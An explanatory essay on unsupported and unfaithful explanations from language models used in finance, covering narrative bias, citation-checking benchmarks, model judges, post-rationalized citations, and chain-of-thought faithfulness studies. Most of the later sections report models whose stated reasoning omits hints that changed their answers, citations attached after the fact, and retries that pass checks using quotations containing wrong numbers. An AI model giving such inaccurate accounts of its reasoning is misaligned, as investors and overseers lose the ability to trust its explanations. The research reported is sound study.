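# Unsupported financial rationales from language models

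## What does it mean for evidence to support a financial explanation?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Investors, banks and researchers give these models news stories, company filings, earnings call transcripts or price histories, and ask them to judge whether a share will rise, whether a borrower will repay, or whether the quarter was a good one. The model usually returns its judgment with a few sentences of explanation, called the rationale, which it may write before or after its answer. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of more than fifty studies, describes the usual arrangement for shares, in which a general-purpose model reads the text of an event and assigns a return score with its reasons.

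An analyst may base a decision on a model's rationale, and a risk team may file it as the record of why a trade took place. How far they can rely on it depends on which of three properties it has, and it can have any one of them without the others. A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. It is supported if the cited source backs it, so that someone who read the source would accept the claim. It is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the model's answer.

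### A retailer's quarter

In a hypothetical case, a retailer reports quarterly revenue up 4% on a year earlier, inventories up 22%, and no change to its guidance, which is management's forecast for the year. The report also mentions a new loyalty scheme. A language model given this report returns "buy".

Inventory grew 22% while sales grew 4%, so the retailer now holds about 17% more stock per dollar of revenue than it did a year ago (1.22 divided by 1.04). This may mean that goods are going unsold and discounts will follow, or that the company stocked up for new shops, and the report doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

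Suppose the rationale is that revenue grew 14%, so demand is strong. If the 14% figure is wrong, anyone can catch the error by checking the company's report.

The model might instead write that the loyalty scheme lifted revenue by 4%. Revenue did rise by 4% and the scheme exists, but nothing in the report connects the two, so the word "lifted" is unsupported. This error is harder to catch because a search of the report for "loyalty" and "4%" finds both.

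A rationale can also be unsupported when every statement in it is true. Suppose a model recommends buying a stock because revenue grew 4% and management kept its guidance, but it leaves out the one figure that weighs against buying, so its conclusion doesn't follow. The evidence has to support each statement, and the statements together have to justify the recommendation. A reviewer who checks each sentence separately will pass this rationale.

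A rationale can be accurate and reasonable without explaining the model's recommendation. Suppose a model returns "buy" for a retailer on the grounds that 4% revenue growth and unchanged guidance outweigh the risk from a 22% rise in inventories, and all of these details match the company's report. A cautious investor might weigh the figures differently but could accept the argument. Someone then edits the report so that revenue fell 4% and management cut its guidance, leaves the rest alone, and runs the model again. If it still returns "buy", the cited figures can hardly have produced the first answer. The retailer's name may have produced it, or the model may return "buy" for most companies. Even a careful comparison of the original rationale with the report would not reveal this problem.

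A rationale can also be faithful but unsupported, as it would be if the model actually misread 4% as 14% and recommended the share for that reason. A rationale of "buy, because this is a well-known company" might be faithful too, even though the report does not support it and few investors would find it convincing. A supported claim can also fail to convince. If management explains in a footnote that inventories rose because a large shipment arrived a month early, a model's claim that the rise is harmless is supported, but a reader who skipped the footnote may take it for an excuse.

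### Why markets hide a bad reason

Bad reasons can go unnoticed for a very long time in markets, while in many other fields they soon lead to wrong answers that people notice. Suppose the retailer's shares rise 3% the next day because a rival closes its stores. The "buy" was right, so the loyalty-scheme explanation looks confirmed even though the rise had a different cause.

It takes many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck. A forecaster who correctly predicts the direction of a share price 53% of the time needs about 1,070 independent forecasts before that record can be distinguished from coin-flipping at the usual 95% level. A single correct forecast multiplies the odds that the forecaster has this skill rather than none by only 1.06 (0.53 divided by 0.50). Both calculations cover only the forecasts, not the reasons behind them.

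Pooling many shares cancels much of the noise in individual price moves. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, headlines from after the end of its training data and formed portfolios from its scores. On about 90% of days, the portfolio matched the direction of the market's initial reaction, which comes too early for investors to trade on. So a model can read news in a way that tracks prices. But the hit rate measures only the model's predictions, and a portfolio can do well even if many of the explanations for individual shares are wrong.

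A deeper problem is that much price movement has no published reason. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) estimated how much of the American stock market's movement news could explain. Surprises in seven monthly series, including dividends, industrial production, interest rates and inflation, explained about a fifth of the variance of monthly returns between 1926 and 1985. A looser method that also included figures from the following months raised the share to between 29% and 39%. They then listed the fifty largest one-day moves since 1946, with the explanation the New York Times had printed for each. The newspaper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices" when the market fell 6.73% in September 1946, and it attributed a 5.33% rise on October 20, 1987, the day after the crash, to investors looking for quality stocks. Cutler and colleagues judged that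 on most of the days with large moves, the news journalists cited was not particularly important.

Later studies of the whole market reached different conclusions. For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) had trained readers read next-day newspaper articles about the 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 on which the American market moved by at least 2.5%. Journalists could not identify a reason for 17% of these jumps, and this share fell from about 35% to 10% over ninety years. Cornell (2013) returned to Cutler and colleagues' question in *What Moves Stock Prices*. In the passage quoted in CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, he concluded that large moves remained as much of a mystery as before and that the unexplained ones had grown.

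Both studies can be right because they address different questions. Baker and colleagues recorded whether a journalist named a cause, and expressly left open whether the size of the move fitted it. Cornell asked whether the day's news was enough to justify a 5% or 10% change in the value of the entire American market. A cause can be real and reported in every newspaper but still be too small to explain the size of the move.

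The mismatch is larger for single shares, the usual subject of a model's rationale. *Stock price jumps* (2008) counted 177,674 sudden price moves and 6,443 news items across 166 shares over 149 days, or about 28 jumps for each item. In *Riding Wavelets* (2024), 4.3% of jumps coincide with news. *So Many Jumps, So Few News* (2024) reports that most relevant news quickly leads to a jump, but the vast majority of jumps have no identifiable public news behind them. The 2008 count found that most news did not move prices, so the link from news to jumps depends on which news counts as relevant. A model therefore has better support when it reasons forward from a filing to a price than when it reasons backward from a price to its cause, as it must when somebody asks why a share fell yesterday.

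The moves may still have had causes. A large holder may have sold, or traders may have known something that nobody published. But neither a writer nor a model can establish such a cause from the published news alone.

Closer reading of the news closes part of the gap. In *Information, trading, and volatility*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2019) used text analysis to identify stories that carried real information about a company, and attributed to them 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight but only 12.4% during trading hours. For price movement after earnings releases, as in the retailer's case, the economists Koijen and Levy reported in a 2026 Chicago Booth article that decades of research could explain 8%, and that language models had helped them raise this to 20%. In *Accounting for News*, Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026) studied 8-K filings, the forms on which American companies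 announce important events, and found that the text accounts for 5.5% of the variance of returns on the day. These percentages measure different things and can't be compared directly. Still, even at 20%, four fifths of the movement after earnings releases remains unexplained, and a fluent paragraph about the retailer will seldom include a warning about this.

Hindsight makes news seem to explain more of a price move than it does. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) adapted to single shares a method that *Explaining Realized Returns* (Kelly, Su and Zhang, 2026) had applied to the whole market. The researchers gave news about S&P 500 companies from January to July 2026 to decision models, which are related to chatbots but return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of prose. After the effects of the market and the sector were removed, same-day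 news explained 0.25% of the variance of a share's daily move with one model and 0.82% with another. When the second model could also see the day's move before explaining it, the figure rose to 15.8%.

Part of that jump is automatic, since the model had access to the answer. Earlier research had found that price moves with news behind them tend to continue and that moves without news tend to reverse. If the explanations had picked out real causes, the explained moves should have lasted better than the rest, but in a later check they did not. Some of the researchers work for the company that develops the news feed, although the result does little to promote it. The models also wrote no prose, so the finding applies to written rationales only by analogy.

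Human market commentary has the same weakness. Baker and colleagues also looked at a small random sample of ordinary days, without large moves, and found that 57% of next-day accounts still gave a reason for what the market had done. A journalist can write that analysts were at a loss, as the New York Times did after a rise of 3.23% in November 1982. A language model prompted for a verdict and a reason has little room to give that answer unless the prompt allows it.

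### Narrative bias

In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the language-model form of this weakness "narrative bias". They define it as a failure in which a model generates coherent causal explanations that the available evidence does not justify. They trace it to training that rewards fluent text and propose tests for it, such as giving the model scrambled inputs to see whether it still produces a detailed story.

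Kong and colleagues give the example of an earnings call summary that presents clean growth and omits scattered warning signs, just as the retailer rationale omits the inventories. The loyalty scheme also fits their definition. The misquoted 14% is closer to hallucination, which they treat as a separate kind of error that is local and correctable. The "buy" that stays the same when the figures are reversed falls outside the definition, because the evidence does support its rationale, even though that evidence played no part in producing the answer. They address this danger separately, warning against treating a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer, as a transparent record of how it reached that answer.

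Narrative bias is one of five problems that Kong and colleagues list. Look-ahead bias arises when a backtest, a trial of a method on past data, uses information from after the forecast date. Survivorship bias comes from leaving failed companies out of the data. They use "objective bias" to mean training that favours confident answers over admitted uncertainty, and "cost bias" to mean ignoring the costs of trading and running the model. They reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from the main conferences of 2023 to 2025 and found that none of the five biases came up in more than 28% of them. Look-ahead bias came up in 26.8% and survivorship bias in 1.2%.

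These percentages describe what researchers write about, not how models behave. A paper can discuss narrative bias at length and use a model that rarely shows it, and a paper's silence on the subject is not evidence about its model either way. The position paper that reports these percentages also includes a survey of the field, which measures concern about the bias. Of the 50 researchers and practitioners who completed it, 60% rated narrative bias very or extremely critical for the reliability of language models in real financial decisions. The paper argues that researchers should check for these biases before they claim a system is fit for use, but it does not measure how often models produce unsupported rationales.

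## Do the cited documents support what the model says about them?

Kong and colleagues did not determine how often models produce unsupported rationales. Measuring this requires checking each statement in a rationale against its source. Researchers have built several benchmarks (standard tests with known answers) that do this for financial documents.

### Checking a rationale step by step

Suppose a model reads the retailer's report and writes, "Buy, because the new loyalty scheme lifted revenue by 4% and management kept its guidance." The checker, a person or another model, first splits this into atomic claims, which are small enough to check one at a time: the company has a new loyalty scheme, revenue rose 4%, the scheme caused the rise, and management kept its guidance. The report supports all of them except the claim about the cause. A single verdict on the whole sentence would not show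 which claim lacks support.

Different types of claims need different checks. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that corrects answers about company filings. It sorts claims into six types: stated numbers, dates and periods, facts about a company, comparisons, references to regulations, and figures calculated from other figures. Without this sorting, the share of unsupported claims left in the answers at least doubled.

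The checker then opens the cited passage and judges whether it supports the claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, counts a source that backs only part of a claim as partial support and doesn't allow the judge to fill in a missing premise. If another document confirms the claim, the claim may be true, but the original citation still counts as bad. A page that fails to load doesn't count as evidence against the claim.

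Benchmarks differ in how they score claims that need two documents. Suppose the model writes that the retailer's growth slowed from 6% last quarter to 4% this quarter, and cites both quarterly reports. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores a claim against each source separately, with 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, so this correct claim would score 0 against each report. *CompareDR* allows the two reports to support the claim jointly.

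The checker has to redo the arithmetic for any calculated figure, because the figure may not appear in the source. The retailer's 17% rise in stock per dollar of revenue, for example, is not in its report. Guo and colleagues use 47 formula templates to check such figures and accept a difference of up to 0.5%. The checker also has to check units and periods, since a figure in thousands can be mistaken for one in millions, and a nine-month total for a quarterly one. In a backtest, the checker also has to confirm that the source existed on the forecast date.

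In the last step, the checker reads the report for passages that weigh against the recommendation, then looks for them in the rationale. The checker would find the 22% rise in inventories only in this step, because the rationale contains no claim about inventories to check.

### Citation precision and recall

Two scores summarise the results. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that have adequate support. The table applies them to a longer invented rationale for the retailer.

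| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 4% | Quarterly report, press release | 2 |
| Management kept its guidance | Quarterly report | 1 |
| The loyalty scheme lifted revenue | Quarterly report | 0 |
| Customers trust the brand | None | 0 |
| The main rival is losing customers | None | 0 |

Three of the four citations support their claim, so precision is 75%. Two of the five claims have support, so recall is 40%. A reader who only checks the links will overestimate how well this rationale is supported.

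Both scores are easy to inflate. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, warn that citations for trivial statements can distort such scores. If the model added ten correctly cited facts about the retailer, such as the address of its head office, precision would rise to 93% and recall to 80%, but the case for buying would be no stronger. If it instead deleted the last three claims in the table, both scores would be 100%, but the rationale would still omit the inventories.

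### Error rates on filings and research reports

Numbers in filings should be the easiest claims to verify. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten open models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, on 1,000 questions about 90 recent annual and quarterly reports from 45 large American companies. Each answer had to give a page and an exact quotation containing the number. A program checked that the quotation was on the page and contained the number, then scored the number against the machine-readable tags that companies attach to the figures they file. With a plain prompt, the models gave correct answers with valid evidence to between 17.1% and 82.7% of the answerable questions.

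Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers came with valid quotations, about 15% of all the answers to answerable questions that passed every check. In 57% of these wrong answers, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong. In another 30%, the model took a figure from the wrong column of the right line. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, one model quoted the correct line, which holds four figures, but answered −2,874 million dollars instead of 3,145 million. An auditor who searched the filing for that quotation would find it, even though the answer was wrong.

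Nandula also let the models try again after telling them which check they had failed. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. A model can pass the checks by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number. Longer reasoning worked better, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it cut these errors from 112 to 56 per 1,000 questions. Larger models probably make fewer of these errors, so the kinds of error are a better guide to current systems than the rates.

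Guo and colleagues measured the share of claims in an answer that the evidence contradicted or did not cover. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was prompted to reason step by step, the share was 18.6% on questions about earnings reports, 15.2% on questions that mix tables and text, and 22.4% on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about American filings. Calculated figures had the highest rate of any claim type, at 28.4%. Better passage retrieval cut the rate on earnings reports from 18.6% to 11.3%, so much of the problem was that the model had not received the right page. Their full system, which also rewrites unsupported claims, lowered the rates to between 3.6% and 4.9%.

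*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-written investment research, which is closer to what an investor reads. Four commercial research agents, which search the web and then write a long report, covered 25 large American companies. One model extracted the atomic claims from each report, about 19 to 27 on average, and other models compared them with the cited web pages. A GPT-5 judge separately scored the reports for qualities such as coherence and depth.

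| Agent | Claims with support | Claims absent from the cited source | Claims impossible to verify | Quality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 2.02 |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 2.12 |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 2.31 |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 2.02 |

Gemini's reports scored highest for quality, but almost a third of their claims lacked verified support. OpenAI's reports had the best support but tied for the lowest quality score. For all four agents, numerical claims had verified support less often than descriptive ones. The agents ran on 2025 models that their makers have since replaced, so the percentages are out of date for these products.

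None of these tests used earnings calls, which may be harder to check because executives often hedge when they answer analysts. Hedged wording such as "approximately" or "roughly" caused 52% of the false alarms in Guo and colleagues' system.

### How reliable are model judges of support?

Many of these rates depend on one model judging another's claims. Models do about as well as people at comparing a claim with a short passage. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model and two human annotators judged the same 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations. The model agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%, and the annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. Whenever the model disagreed with an annotator, the model was stricter. In a sample of 102 claims in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 was also strict, rejecting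 12 that a human annotator had accepted.

Even with about 90% agreement, the measured error rate can be badly wrong. Suppose that 5% of the claims in a report are unsupported, and that a judge is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It would correctly flag 4.5% of the claims and wrongly flag 9.5%, so the published rate would be 14%, nearly three times the true one. About two out of three flags would be false alarms. Ranking several models with the same judge is safer than relying on any single percentage, provided the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

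Model judges do much worse when the verdict depends on a calculation. In *VeriFin*, Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) had a model judge GPT-5.5's answers to 67 numerical questions from FinanceBench. The judge accepted nine wrong answers, and the published rates imply that there were ten in total. Hall and colleagues' program takes the figures from the filing's machine-readable tags, finds the formula without using the answer, and uses a mathematical solver to test whether the answer follows. It accepted no wrong answers in any of their tests.

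That caution also led the program to reject six correct answers among the same 67 and decline to rule on 20, while it accepted 34 correct ones. Hall and colleagues had entered 19 definitions specifically for FinanceBench, so the program may abstain more often on unfamiliar questions.

A judge can also reject nearly everything. In *FinVerBench* (2026), models looked for inconsistencies in the annual financial statements of 43 large American companies. With a checklist prompt, nine of fourteen complete runs flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements as faulty, while one flagged none of them. A high catch rate is therefore little evidence that a judge is accurate unless the false-alarm rate is also known.

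Adding more judges does not solve this. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that a majority vote among judges with arbitrary thresholds is still not tied to the truth, and recommends calibrating them on cases with known answers. Agreement between judges can also mislead. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another on the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning far more than three human annotators did, yet their scores correlated only weakly with the human average. The annotators barely agreed among themselves, which limits how closely any judge could match them, and comprehensiveness is a vaguer standard than whether a document supports a claim.

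### Four chatbots and the Spanish stock market

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested chatbots as stock pickers in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper published in March 2026 by the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores for stronger predictions that a share would beat the market. They used a casual question, a structured prompt that set twelve measures and their weights, and a dialogue in which a person reviewed the structured prompt's answer and corrected its mistakes. They call the dialogue "chain-of-thought", though that term usually means something else.

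They catalogue 22 kinds of failure in four groups:

- Retrieval: a chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, to assess Amadeus IT Group, and in another case a chatbot combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price.
- Interpretation: a chatbot read that a company was "overvalued" and turned this into a price-to-earnings ratio of 22.
- Calculation: a chatbot reported a weighted score of 0.71 where the correct result was 0.56.
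- Transparency and self-correction: a chatbot gave every bank the same default score of 0.85, and in another case a chatbot admitted an error and went on using the wrong figure.

Checking the sources would catch the wrong company and the invented ratio, and redoing the calculation would catch the incorrect 0.71. Some misreadings would pass both checks. The chatbots sometimes counted a low price-to-earnings ratio against a share, although the scoring scheme treats it as a sign that the share is cheap. The figure and its citation can both be correct, so a reader would need to know what the ratio means to notice the problem. Even then, whether it is a misreading depends on the scheme, since a low ratio can also mean that investors expect profits to fall.

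Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call the danger a "fluency trap" because the text reads well and so the mistakes go unnoticed. Their catalogue shows which failures occur, but they give no error rates because, they say, these depend too much on the prompt and the model. They do report that failures became rarer over the ten months.

They also used the scores to make simulated trades, buying the five highest-scored shares and betting against the five lowest. These portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month with the casual question, 2.24% with the structured prompt and 3.04% with human correction. But the percentage of correct calls across all 35 companies hardly changed, at 55.4%, 57.9% and 57.1% respectively, and ten months is a short record. The corrections could also continue past the first trading day of the month, so the reviewers may have known how prices had started to move, even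 though they restricted themselves to earlier data.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk gave three of the chatbots the official filings that each company had released in the previous month, and their forecasts became more accurate. This supports giving models primary documents, but it doesn't show that the explanations matched the filings any better, because the gain was in the forecasts. Both researchers work for the CNMV, the regulator, and they note that the paper does not necessarily reflect its views.

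### Evidence left out

Selective citation means citing the evidence for a conclusion and omitting the evidence against it, as the retailer rationale does with the inventories. The closest measurement comes from outside finance. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had the model DeepSeek-R1 label film reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries, and explain each label. To identify the evidence in each text, Patil trained simple classifiers that weight every word for or against a label. Patil then took up to five of the strongest words on each side and counted how many appeared in the model's explanation.

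When DeepSeek-R1 labelled a news item correctly, its explanation mentioned 53% of the supporting words and 15% of the contradicting ones, compared with 47% and 25% when the label was wrong. The same pattern was weaker for film reviews, with 28% and 13% for correct labels and 21% and 20% for wrong ones.

A rationale full of contrary evidence does not necessarily signal a wrong answer, because Patil's method section defines "supporting" and "contradicting" relative to the classifier's label, which may differ from the model's. When the model is wrong and the classifier is right, a word counted as contradicting may favour the model's answer, in which case the explanation contains evidence for its conclusion, as usual.

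The correct cases are easier to interpret, and their explanations are heavily one-sided. That alone is not a fault, because a short explanation should give the main reasons, and a film review can contain the word "dull" without being negative. An omission matters when the missing passage could change a reasonable reader's decision. A 22% rise in a retailer's inventories could do that, but counting words can't show whether an omission matters.

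### Causes drawn from associations

The claim that the loyalty scheme lifted revenue is an example of causal overreach, in which a model infers that one thing caused another just because they occurred together. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, looked for this error in simulated trading. Several copies of a model, each with a role such as value investor or technical analyst, proposed portfolios, criticised one another and revised their proposals. Each copy had to cite numbered evidence from a memo on the market and its companies.

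A GPT-5 judge scored their reasoning from 0 to 1 on logic, evidence, attention to alternatives, and causal alignment, meaning whether the evidence was strong enough for the causal claims. Causal alignment consistently scored lowest, at 0.65 to 0.81, and the judge flagged causal overreach in most rounds. The problem was worst for the technical analyst, who trades on patterns in past prices. A typical pattern is momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, which can be useful for forecasting even if nobody knows its cause.

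The experiment's design may explain part of the overreach. The more elaborate prompts required every proposal to include at least one claim about a cause or a risk, and an association alone did not count. This gave the technical analyst a reason to present a pattern as a cause. A rationale such as "shares like this have tended to rise" would have been better supported, but it would not have met the requirement. Huang and colleagues accept that a single causal standard is unfair to the technical analyst role.

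Financial results cannot show whether the judge was right. Across 210 runs, the overall reasoning score had almost no correlation with returns (0.03) or risk-adjusted returns (0.07). Making agents with low causal scores revise their arguments raised the scores without improving the portfolios. This fits the earlier point that market returns are a poor way to detect bad reasons.

### Citations added after the answer

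A document can support a sentence without having been used to write it. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system retrieves documents and a model answers from them with citations. But the model may instead answer from what it learned in training and then cite whichever document seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal influence on it.

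Every check described so far would pass a citation that the model added after writing the claim, as long as the document supports it. Wallat and colleagues designed a test to address this. They had Command R+, a model built for such tasks, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words of its answer into a passage it had not cited for them and asked again. If the citation moves to the altered passage, the model is probably matching words. Among cases where the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when that passage was random and 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited.

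Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

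With relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. The control, which left out the planted words, mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the high rate with them is not evidence that the planted words attracted the citations.

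The test shows that a few matching words can be enough to move a citation, but these rates are not direct counts of citations added afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation that moves may be legitimate, because the model was told to answer from the passages and the newly cited passage now contains the words. The test can also miss cases, because a citation that stays where it was may still have been added afterwards.

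Khan and Bhuyan found no detectable improvement in three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. One did slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller benefit is possible. In this test, the agents worked from fixed passages and could not run their own searches.

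Neither experiment used financial documents, where the risk probably varies with the claim. If a company published a revenue figure after a model's training ended, the model could not have learned it in training, so a correct and precise figure very likely came from the new filing. But a model could write "the brand is strong" about a famous retailer without opening the report, then find a matching sentence in it.

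## Why can a model's stated reasons differ from the basis of its answer?

A language model can attach a whole rationale to a recommendation it has already made, just as it can attach a citation to an earlier claim. It can do this because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model runs all the text so far through a fixed series of calculations, which give a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

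Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text after k steps, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Only the text carries over from one step to the next. Systems do store some internal calculations to save time, but the stored values contain nothing that the model could not recompute from the text.

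### Reasons after the answer and reasons before it

Suppose a prompt asks for a recommendation on the retailer, followed by a reason. The model writes "buy" before it writes any of the rationale, so the rationale cannot have caused the recommendation. It then continues with text that is likely to follow "buy", usually a case for buying. Models often choose at random among the likely tokens. If the same model had happened to pick "sell" when given the same report, it would probably have cited the 22% rise in inventories.

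A rationale written after the answer can still be faithful. The model still has the report and may cite the figures that made "buy" likely, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it will.

If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model computes its answer from text that includes its chain of thought, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the order alone does not show that the reasoning did affect it. Something in the report or the prompt may have made "buy" almost certain before the model wrote its first step.

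### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model leaves out reasons by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They included solved multiple-choice questions in the prompt as examples and reordered the options so that the right answer always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

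Those models are now old, and developers have since trained reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of these reasoning models by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. A hint counted as an influence if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

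| What the hint told the model | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags on the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

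The two hints that models acknowledged least often most closely resemble things an investor might mention in passing, such as an earlier recommendation or an expert's opinion.

The exact rates vary between tests and scoring methods. A second method, a keyword search followed by a panel of three model judges, put the overall figure at 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve models under this method, with 98.9%, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, with 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's test, 59% in one by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and updates to the model may explain the difference from Anthropic's figure. Models may also have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint and landed on the hinted option by chance.

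Reasoning models seem to acknowledge hints more often than ordinary ones. In Chua and Evans's test, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, acknowledged them only 7% of the time. But none of the twelve models in Young's study is among the leading closed models of late 2026, so the ranking may not apply to them.

Final answers omit the hint much more often than chains of thought do, so someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about it. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select one option, which left little reason to discuss hints.

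Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this kind of test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text can list everything that affected an answer. On multi-step questions, many chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when given a larger computing budget. So a chain of thought that omits the hint may still report other factors that mattered. But the hint is the only factor known to have changed the answer, so a reader who wants to know why the model chose this answer over another needs to know about it.

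### Damaging the reasoning

Researchers can plant cues to test whether something outside the reasoning affected the answer. To test whether the reasoning itself affected the answer, they can corrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

Lanham and colleagues gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In one test, they cut its chain of thought short and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the whole population own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6% from the altered figure and chose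 a wrong option.

The results depended heavily on the task. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The model often didn't need written steps when the question was easy. Without them, it answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly, but only 28% of the algebra problems. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the algebra problems to 43%.

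Larger models can more often reach the same answer without written reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. But larger models don't always explain themselves worse. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, although that is a different measure.

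If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is damaged, the answer probably did not depend on that reasoning, but a changed answer is weaker evidence that it did. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted a misleading argument, every model changed more than half its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. These models did not need their own reasoning to reach the answer, but they would follow bad reasoning if it was there. A changed answer therefore shows that text can sway a model, but not that the model's original reasons produced its original answer.

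### Reading the answer from inside the model

Both kinds of test use only the model's inputs and outputs. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from those numbers.

Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. They subtracted the average activations for questions the model later answered "no" from the average for those it answered "yes", then scored new questions by how closely their activations matched this difference. Accuracy was the chance that a question answered "yes" scored higher than one answered "no", so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy was above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88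 on logic problems, where written reasoning generally helped most.

A good prediction does not prove that the model had settled on an answer, because the probe may only be detecting that the question has an obvious answer, which almost any process would reach. So Cox and colleagues also added the "yes" or "no" pattern to the activations while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than changes of the same size in random directions.

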